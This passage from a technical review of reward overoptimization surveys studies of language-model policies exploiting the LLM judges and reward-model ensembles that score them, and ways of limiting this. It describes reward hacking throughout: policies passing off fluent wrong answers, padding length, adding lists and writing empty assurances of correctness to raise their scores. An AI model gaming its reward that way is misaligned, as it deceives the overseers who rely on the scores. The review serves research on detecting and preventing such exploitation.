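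Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that the high gold scores came from outputs that misled the gold judge too, so we can't tell from the gold curve whether the policies improved. Policies exploited both kinds of judge, and the main difference is whether the gold judge detected the exploitation.

This changes how the test results in the table should be interpreted. Distillation teaches a judge to reach the gold judge's scores by similar reasoning, so a response that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. A judge trained on the scores alone has more weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, and the gold score falls when a policy finds them. The tests are therefore good evidence about what makes a small judge resemble a large one, but they don't show that a judge with these features is harder to exploit.

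The results for judges without reasoning are more reliable, because a gold score that falls while the training judge's score keeps rising is a clear sign of exploitation, even if the gold judge has its own weaknesses. The evidence that size helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that reasoning helps.

Distilled reasoning might still help in a shorter run. Some of the slow rise in the first several hundred steps may have been real improvement, but finding out would require human ratings or a task with checkable answers.

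### A study in which reasoning did worse

Raychev and colleagues also compared judges with and without reasoning, using Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters and judged without reasoning. They trained it to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, and it was right for 79% of held-out pairs. They trained the policies with online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes two new stories, the judge picks the better one, and a DPO update follows.

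The study agrees with Liu and colleagues on size. It measures quality in Elo points, where a lead of 100 predicts winning 64% of comparisons. For a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges without reasoning, the five best gold ratings in each run averaged 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. The 163-point gap between the lowest and highest averages corresponds to winning about 72% of comparisons. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

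In the study, reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's choices more accurately at every size, but policies trained with non-reasoning judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. Their average lead was 126 points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. By the end of training, policies trained with reasoning judges had fallen an average of 130 points from their peak, compared with 60 for the others. Training one reasoning judge for 300 steps instead of 250 raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the policy trained with it was worse.

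One likely reason for the disagreement is the training method. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. Raychev's judges without reasoning learned directly from the correct verdicts, so the two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in reasoning.

The two studies also used different gold judges, and in each study the best-performing judges reached their verdicts in the same way as the gold judge. Liu and colleagues used a gold judge that reasons before scoring, and the judges that learned to imitate its reasoning got the best gold scores. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the gold judge answers immediately, as do the judges that performed best. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences between their gold judge and the judges without reasoning may explain part of the advantage,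 but they did not test this.

Their other checks give further reason for caution. A different and much larger Qwen3 judge compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy at their peaks and preferred the policy trained without reasoning in 42, close to an even split. In one setting where that policy had the higher gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold judge evidently gave high ratings to stories that would seem repetitive to anyone who read several.

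So neither study shows whether reasoning makes a judge easier or harder to exploit. A fairer test would train both kinds of judge on the same information and use one gold measure that resembles neither, such as human ratings.

### The judge's ability and the policy–judge gap

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The policy began slightly below the judge's level and soon overtook it. The scores the judge gave then rose while the share of correct answers fell. The policy exploited an even weaker judge faster.

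Weakening the judge also puts it further behind the policy, so either the judge's own ability or the gap between the two could explain the result. If the gap matters, the builder must upgrade the judge whenever the policy improves. If the judge's own ability matters, a good enough judge might work for several generations of policy.

Wang tried to separate the explanations by training two policies against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems. Wang tested 12 policy–judge pairings, with two to four training runs for each. The judges had no special training for the task and answered "Yes" or "No" without reasoning.

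To compare judges that differ in strictness, Wang first set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers above that threshold, and the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0},$$

where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training. It is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than at the start and 1 if it accepts them all. For the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the rate rose from 16% to 47%, so the fooled fraction was 0.31/0.84, or 0.37.

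The next table gives the results for the smaller policy. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The plateau is the average fooled fraction over steps 101–150.

| Judge | AUC | Steps until h reaches 0.3 | Plateau | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
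| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.76 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge had the lower plateau. Across families, size predicted the plateau poorly, since the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus ranging from 0.37 to 0.85. The OLMo judge with 7 billion parameters did no better than the Qwen judge with 3 billion. Public reward models with scalar heads show a similar pattern.

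No judge produced a clear improvement, so these results don't show a peak followed by a fall. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points in 150 steps. The smaller policy made no detectable progress even with this perfect reward, so its failure to improve under the judges may not be due to the judges. The falls in accuracy under the weaker judges are more informative than that failure.

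Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between AUC and the plateau was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Judges that were better at telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones before training tended to accept fewer wrong answers later. The correlation between the gap and the plateau was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance also count against the gap explanation. One paired the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter one. The first judge had the greater advantage over its policy, so if the gap determined the timing, exploitation should have come later with that judge. Instead, the fooled fraction reached one half 3.5 times sooner.

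But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Wang defines the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}},$$

with the policy's starting accuracy in the second term. For any one policy that term is constant, so the gap and AUC rank the judges in exactly the same order. Only the contrast between policies can distinguish them, and there were just two policies. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations with the plateau runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The pairings also share judges and policies, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

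Wang also didn't test a judge clearly weaker than its policy, the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues. The only judge smaller than its policy was a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, paired with the larger policy, and it solved GSM8K problems about as well as that policy. Its plateau was 0.98, but the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge already had a plateau of 0.97 with the same policy, which left almost no room for a worse result. Wang's findings therefore don't contradict those of Kenton and colleagues, but they do show that judges at least as capable as the policy can still fail badly.

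A builder could measure a candidate judge's AUC on the policy's own answers before training. This takes much less compute than a full run, but it requires a set of problems with known answers. To test the method, Wang predicted the plateaus of three further judges before seeing their results. Ranking the judges by AUC gave the right order, which would happen by chance one time in six. Wang limits the finding to judges without special training, because other researchers found that policies still exploit judges trained to check mathematics, even though those judges are more accurate.

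### Making the judge solve the problem first

The wrong answers that Wang's judges accepted were mostly ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted it, though a judge that did the sum itself would probably have caught the error.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on the results. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. A larger judge gave only partial protection. A 14-billion-parameter judge that had played no part in training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before the smaller model's training and 77% afterward.

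Telling the judge to recompute the solution and compare the results did not help much, as it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, even though the proposed answer was still in view. The rate stayed at zero when this method was used as the reward during training.

The order matters because a judge that reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. A rate of 72% means that the judge's supposed recalculation was following the answer it had been shown. The same may be true of any written reasoning that starts from the response, which would help explain why a trace alone did so little to stop policies from exploiting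 the judge in the other studies.

The protection depends on how well the judge can solve the problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved about two thirds of the problems that Kenton and colleagues used, so by the same argument it could accept about a third of wrong answers, or more if the policy's mistakes fall on the harder problems. It could accept still more if the policy moves on to problems that the judge can't solve, and then the gap between the policy and the judge would matter.

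The method also requires an answer that the judge can compare with its own. Two good short stories or counselling replies may have nothing in common, so a mismatch would prove little. For such tasks, a builder who uses a judge should have people read samples of the responses throughout training, even if the judge agrees closely with a stronger model.

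## Combining several reward models

Having a judge write its own answer first works only when there is a definite answer to compare. For open-ended tasks, scoring each response with several reward models may offer similar protection. How much this helps depends on how different the models' mistakes are.

### Rules for combining the scores

Suppose an ensemble has $k$ members, which give a response the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$. Coste and colleagues compare three ways to turn these into one reward:

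$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{pen}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

The penalized mean is the members' mean score minus $\lambda$ times the variance of their scores, so a response is penalized more when those scores differ more. The table shows each rule's score for three responses to the same prompt, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

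| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| B | 4.0, 0.5, 1.8 | 2.10 | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| C | 4.0, 3.9, 4.1 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 4.00 |

The mean ranks B above A, because one very high score outweighs two lower ones. The minimum and the penalized mean rank A higher. If B earned its 4.0 by exploiting a flaw in the first member, these two rules keep the exploit from putting B ahead. But they would also reject an excellent response that a single member underrates.

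Response C wins under every rule. If C is bad but all three members overrate it, no way of combining these scores will reveal the problem.

### Anchoring the scores

The minimum and the penalized mean compare the members' scores with one another. This makes sense only if the scores share a zero point, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine that point for any prompt.

Suppose the first member scores every response to this prompt 3 points lower, which leaves its preferences unchanged. A's scores are now −1.0, 1.8 and 1.9, and B's are 1.0, 0.5 and 1.8. The minimum is −1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, so B wins. B also wins under the penalized mean, by 0.96 to about 0. The shift has reversed the choice under both rules. It does not affect the choice under the plain mean, because both averages fall by exactly 1 point.

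Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix the zero point during training by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \eta\,(r_{\text{chosen}} + r_{\text{rejected}})^2$$

With a small $\eta$ (they use 0.01), this pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero without much effect on the gap between them. Standardizing each member's scores over a whole dataset is not a full substitute, because it corrects the member's overall average but leaves offsets that vary from prompt to prompt (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*).

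### Members that differ in their fine-tuning seed

The simplest ensemble consists of copies of one pretrained model, each fine-tuned with a different random seed. Coste and colleagues trained five such copies, each on the full dataset because training on less data would have made each one worse. The seed changed only the starting weights of the head and the order of the comparisons. Each copy had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, depending on the experiment, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

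When each reward model had 44 million parameters, best-of-n reached a final gold score about 30% higher with an ensemble than with an average single model. The improvement was about 75% when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Using the minimum or the penalized mean of the models' scores did not lead to overoptimization in these tests, which ended at 8.4 nats. Using the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

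A percentage gain in gold score depends on where the scale's zero is, and these gains look more modest when expressed as win rates. With noisy labels, the response chosen by the ensemble beat the one chosen by a single member in about 58% of comparisons under each of the three rules, according to the gold model.

PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the penalized mean reduced overoptimization but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it while barely lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which also prevented much of the real improvement. With the smaller penalty, the ensemble runs stayed stable even when Coste and colleagues extended them from 3,000 steps to 10,000.

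They also tracked how much the members disagreed during PPO with noisy labels. The variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the penalized mean with $\lambda = 0.1$. The policy trained on the mean had evidently moved towards responses like B, which some members overrate and others don't.

The next table gives win rates against single reward models of the same size, with 25% label noise and $\lambda = 0.5$. PPO ran twice as long with the larger members because the policies trained with them changed more slowly.

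| Size of each member | Best-of-n, mean | Best-of-n, penalized mean | PPO, mean | PPO, penalized mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Ensembles helped at both sizes, so a builder can add their benefit to the one Gao and colleagues found from larger reward models. Averaging alone accounts for most of the gain under best-of-n. Under PPO, the average of five tiny reward models was hardly better than one of them, and the variance penalty added 7 or 8 points. PPO moves a policy further than best-of-n does, so it presumably leads to more responses that only some members overrate.

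Adding a fourth model to the ensemble improved results noticeably over three, but a fifth added little. Training five models and keeping only the best would be hard, because results on held-out data didn't show which one was best. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize in best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

### Members that differ in their pretraining seed

Five models with nearly equal accuracy can behave so differently because of underspecification. Many different scoring functions fit the comparisons equally well, and which one a training run learns depends on chance. The functions agree on responses like those in the data but may diverge on the unusual responses that optimization produces.

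Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much of this chance variation comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. They pretrained T5 models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The seed determined a model's initial weights and the sample of text it saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. Two tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and the other for chatbot replies. In a third, the models learned to check whether a summary agrees with its source article.

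The accuracy of the 25 models on held-out data had a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point or less, but their choices varied much more. When two 3-billion-parameter models picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57% of the time if they shared a pretrained backbone and 40% if they didn't.

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared how different reward models scored the same summaries. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.2 points above an average summary. Models fine-tuned from the same backbone scored that choice 2.0 points above average, and models with other backbones scored it 1.7 points above. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretraining run, and a test with a second model from the same backbone would have missed more than half of that quarter. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that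 the two-model test by Bai and colleagues similarly understated exploitation because its training and test models shared pretraining data.

The researchers built ensembles of five reward models and used each ensemble's mean score to choose the best of 64 summaries. They then used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy.

| Size of each member | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
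|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The table also shows how ensembles compare with larger single models. Five 770-million-parameter models from different pretraining seeds (3.9 billion parameters in total) did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model. Five of the smallest models (1.1 billion in total) did clearly worse than a single 770-million-parameter model. Ensembles compared somewhat better with larger single models on chatbot replies. Still, a larger pretrained backbone from the same family, if one is available, is probably a better first choice than an ensemble. The judge was a large T5 model trained on the same comparisons, so its scores may be slightly biased towards the larger models.

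The designs differed more under reinforcement learning. The next table shows the judge's average score for the trained policy's summaries. Each cell lists the score with a KL penalty weight of 0.03, then the score with 0.01, which allows more optimization.

| Size of each member | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
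| 770 million | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With the smallest models, weakening the penalty made the summaries worse for every design. With 770 million parameters, it improved them only if the ensemble's members had different pretraining. At 3 billion, it improved them for every design, and the two kinds of ensemble did equally well. Larger models and more diverse pretraining both seem to delay overoptimization, with size having the larger effect.

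These scores may be too high for all the designs. Eisenstein and colleagues also used a second judge, PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data. It also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than the T5 judge's did.

### Exploits that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the policies' outputs and found several exploits that the ensembles had not prevented. About 8% of the chatbot replies in the preference data contained lists, and the share was roughly the same for chosen and rejected replies. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble with five pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's replies contained lists. Three of the five members produced the same effect when used alone.

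Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people chose were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. The policies also copied longer passages from the posts. In the third task, which rewarded agreement with the source, policies learned to write short, vague summaries and to leave out numbers. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these summaries because they contained few facts that could be wrong.

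The members can all rate such unusual text highly because they have learned the same trend from ordinary text. Suppose that three of them have learned that every extra 10 words in a summary is worth 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points respectively. They give a summary 100 words longer than usual bonuses of 9, 10 and 11 points. Their estimates are further apart than before, but all three rate the summary as outstanding. The minimum is 9 and, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized mean is 9.67. Adding words would keep raising the penalized mean until the summary was 1,500 words longer than usual. The training data contained no summaries of that length, so nothing corrected the trend.

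This matches Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation. Ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, where small differences between members change whether a response is judged good or bad. But optimization moves the policy far from the training data, where ensembles underestimate uncertainty because their members extrapolate in the same way.

Afrin and Shihab describe the effect of shared errors mathematically. If each of $J$ members has errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$, the error of their mean has variance

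$$v = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Averaging five reward models cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's if their errors are independent, but only to 0.6 of it if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. About 1.7 independent models would give the same reduction. Adding more models can never bring the variance below $\rho\sigma^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of a single model. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would therefore reduce the variance only as much as two independent ones.

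Afrin and Shihab also prove a limit on how far best-of-n can inflate the score, under an assumption that rules out very heavy-tailed errors. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the selected response's average score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$. For five members with a correlation of 0.5, this limit is 23% lower than for a single model at every $n$, but it still grows as $n$ increases.

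In a test with learned judges from several model families, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By the same formula, adding more equally correlated judges could never raise that figure above 1.8. The estimate is rough because Afrin and Shihab had to measure quality with another learned model. Random errors in that model make the judges look more alike than they are, and errors it shares with the judges go undetected.

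They also prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose all three members overrate response C by 3 points. Their scores, and therefore their disagreement, are identical to those of three accurate members judging a response that really is 3 points better. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the ensemble.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic theorem. A policy optimized against the average of $n$ reward models approaches the result of optimizing the true reward, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of models would halve the gap. But the proof assumes that the models are independent and that their errors cancel out on average for every response. Reward models trained on comparisons that favour length do not meet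 this condition, because their average also favours length. The paper leaves this kind of systematic bias to future work.

### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, and that adding a small KL penalty does the same in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it. The conclusions differ largely because the two studies could detect different kinds of error.

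Coste and colleagues labelled their data with a gold model, then flipped some of the labels at random. Random flips don't favour any particular style, so they don't lead the ensemble's members to overrate the same one. But human annotators have consistent tastes, and every member trained on their choices can learn and exaggerate the same ones.

The experiments also used the gold model to define quality, so they could not detect a bias that it shared with the ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the copying by reading the responses and counting how often each occurred.

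Some of Coste and colleagues' sample answers suggest that their policies had weaknesses of this kind too. The prompt was to name the airport closest to Seattle. After PPO against a single reward model, the policy names the right airport and then says repeatedly that it is a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the penalized mean avoid the repetition, but one places the airport 43 miles from the city and the other 70 miles east of it. The airport is about 14 miles south of the centre. A policy with 1.4 billion parameters may not have learned the distance, but training against the ensembles evidently did not lead it to leave the distance out. One prompt is weak evidence, though Coste and colleagues count these answers among their strong results.

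The training procedures also differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each KL penalty, whereas Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during a run. Partway through a run, a policy may not yet have learned to produce every kind of output that its reward model scores too highly.

The studies also disagree about the best rule for combining scores. With human preference data, Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences, with the mean usually at or near the top and the minimum generally worse. The cautious rules did slightly better only for summaries judged by the smaller models. This makes sense if the members share most of the damaging errors in human data. A penalty for disagreement then catches fewer errors, but it still lowers the scores of good responses that the members disagree on.

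### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of separate models multiplies the memory and computing needed to score each response, and pretraining each model from a different seed multiplies the computing needed for pretraining too. Designs whose members share more of the network need less memory and computing.

| Design | What the members share | What differs | Passes through the backbone per response |
|---|---|---|---|
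| Pretraining seeds | Comparisons | All weights | One per member |
| Fine-tuning seeds | Comparisons and pretrained starting point | All fine-tuned weights | One per member |
| LoRA ensemble | The pretrained weights themselves | Adapters | One per member |
| Several heads | The whole backbone | Heads | One |
| Weight averaging | Pretrained starting point | Nothing, once averaged | One |

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter backbone, trained the backbone and heads together, and used the lowest of the three scores. They ran PPO for 15 passes through the data and measured the result with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. With three heads, it stayed high and ended close to the score for three separate reward models.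 The three-head model also needed only one pass through the comparison data, while each separate model needed three.

This is encouraging, but the separate models differed only in fine-tuning, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that such members are not very diverse, so they are a fairly weak baseline to match. The proxies, the policy and the gold model also came from the same family, OPT, so the gold model may have shared some of the proxies' errors. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study of summaries in which disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to their errors.

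*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) saves even more by training ten heads on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma backbone. The heads have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and the ensemble takes up 9.3 GB of storage instead of about 90 GB for ten separate models. The heads still disagree, although they all learned from the same data.

That disagreement comes from the heads' random starting weights. Each training step moves a linear head along the difference between a chosen and a rejected hidden state, so the heads stay close to their starting weights in directions where the training pairs hardly differ. They will therefore disagree about a response that is unusual in one of those directions, which is useful. In directions that the data covers well, long training makes all the heads give the same answer, including any shared bias toward longer responses.

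LoRA ensembles allow more variety, because each adapter can change the hidden states. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members were still too similar for their disagreement to be a good measure of uncertainty. They therefore reward the members for differing. Each adapter contains a matrix $A$, and they stack these matrices into one and raise the ratio

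$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F},$$

where the numerator is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two members each have a single row of length 1, the ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular. The policy's reward is then the average score minus a penalty based on the standard deviation.

Zhai and colleagues tested the penalty with reward models of 350 million and 7 billion parameters and report that it was important for limiting overoptimization. In the larger test, however, the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, so it may not have been good enough to detect what the policy exploited. Pushing the adapters' weights apart doesn't guarantee that their errors differ, because different weights can produce the same preference for long answers. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a direct comparison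 in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads, as one would expect if sharing less of the network helps.

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and then average their weights to make one:

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m$$

Averaging the weights of several reward models works when they are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, because they stay close enough that networks with weights between theirs also perform well. The abstract of *WARM* calls this linear mode connectivity. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces a network whose outputs are useless. For linear heads on a frozen backbone, averaging the weights gives exactly the same result as averaging the scores, but for whole networks the results are only similar.

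The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one. Ramé and colleagues report that, in a summarization task, a policy trained against it won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against one ordinary reward model. But the merged model gives only one score, so the builder can no longer penalize disagreement among the members or use their lowest score. The members must also share a pretrained model, which rules out the different pretraining seeds that helped most in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

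Another option is to estimate uncertainty from the last layer of a single reward model, an approach that Ahmed and colleagues mention as concurrent work. In the standard Bayesian treatment of a linear head, the uncertainty of a score is

$$u(h) = \sqrt{h^\top \Sigma\, h},$$

where $h$ is the response's hidden state and $\Sigma$ describes how uncertain the head's weights remain after training. Weights stay uncertain in directions that the training data barely covered, so $u$ grows as a response moves further in those directions. This is closer to what Eisenstein and colleagues call for, a measure that takes account of distance from the preference data. However, it can't flag a bad answer whose hidden state looks like that of a good one.

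### Ensembles of newer models

There is little evidence from larger and more recent models. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, includes an ensemble baseline, but it consists of five fine-tuned copies of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested an ensemble of judges from different developers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K mathematics problems. The reward was the log probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but it collapsed when training continued far beyond that point, even as the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer must be correct.

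They then added three fixed judges, Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, and averaged the logarithms of the four judges' probabilities of "Yes". A single low probability reduces the reward more under this rule than under an ordinary average. If three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the result corresponds to a probability of 0.31, compared with an ordinary average of 0.75. The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the policy had again found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the judges accepted for wrong answers.

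The four judges came from separate pretraining runs at different organizations, so they should have been more diverse than five T5 models that differed only in their seed, but they still shared an exploit. One judge was the policy itself, which changed during training, so the ensemble had only three fixed members. Even so, the policy needed approval from most of the judges, and the exploit was enough to get it.

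Afrin and Shihab tested milder optimization, using five judges to score 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. The answers came from a language model with only 360 million parameters. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, about 3 percentage points more than using a typical single judge. Perfect selection would have given 37%. None of the more elaborate rules, including taking the minimum score and penalizing uncertainty, was reliably better than averaging. Correct answers were so rare that the test could easily have missed a moderate difference between rules.

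Outside information did stop the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's experiments. In a version with the policy as its only judge, accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given the correct answers to 10% of the training problems, and declined only slightly when it was given 1%. The policy gets no indication of which problems these are, so a persuasive template that earns reward on the other problems will sometimes fail. For stories or advice, human ratings of a small random sample of responses might serve the same purpose, but Rentschler and Roberts tested this only on problems with known answers.

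## Probing a trained reward model for exploitable features

If the reward models in an ensemble share an error, a developer with access to a model's weights can look for it in the hidden states that the head uses to compute the score. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a response, such as its length or tone, from the hidden state alone.

To train a probe, a researcher collects responses labelled for the property, runs them through the reward model and saves the hidden state that the head would read. The reward model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest probe is the difference between two averages, scaled to length 1:

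$$p = \frac{\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}}{\|\bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}\|}$$

Here $\bar h_{+}$ is the average hidden state of responses with the property and $\bar h_{-}$ the average of those without it. The probe uses a new response's position along this direction, $p \cdot h$, to predict whether it has the property. Other probes learn their weights by minimizing a classification loss. If a probe of either kind is accurate on new responses, the hidden states contain information about the property that a weighted sum can extract.

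### Present, used and exploitable

A feature can be present in the hidden states without affecting the score. Suppose a hidden state $h$ has two numbers, one for quality and one for formality, and the head computes the score $r = w \cdot h$ with weights $w = (1, 0)$. A formal response at (2, 1) and a casual one at (2, −1) both score 2. The probe $p = (0, 1)$ always distinguishes formal from casual responses, but formality has no effect on the score.

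With $w = (1, 0.5)$, the same responses score 2.5 and 1.5, so the score does depend on formality. A policy can exploit this only if it can write more formally and doing so raises the score through formality by more than it lowers the score through quality. Testing this requires optimizing a policy against the reward model.

A probe can also suggest a dependence that doesn't exist. Take $w = (1, 0)$ again, but suppose the formal responses used to build the probe were also better than the casual ones, averaging (2.5, 1) compared with (1.5, −1). The difference, (1, 2), has a cosine of 0.45 with $w$, so a researcher might conclude that the model rewards formality even though it rewards only quality.

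*reward-lens* reports the cosine between the reward head's weight vector $w$ and six concept directions in an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Confidence (0.26) and hedging (0.25) are near opposites, yet both appear to raise the score, so their directions probably share some other component. Adding each direction to the model's activations raised the score by about 2.9 times its cosine. A linear head would produce this pattern anyway if the direction was added just before it, so the test adds little to the cosines. Agreement had the highest cosine (0.34), but in a comparison of only two pairs of actual texts, the model scored the sycophantic version lower.

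Identifying which parts of the network produce a preference is also hard. The library measures how much each of 64 components contributes to a score, and how far the score moves when that component's output is replaced with its output for the other response. The rankings from these two measurements disagreed, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 for the Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages come from three response pairs per model, but they are a good reason not to assume that a component with a large contribution causes the preference.

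### Probing for several preferences at once

*Probing Preference Representations* uses probes to compare reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, the researchers trained a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and tested it on about 1,000 more. The easy version has two labels per task, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version adds a third in between. The main results cover 11 public reward models and five baselines, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. These are some of them:

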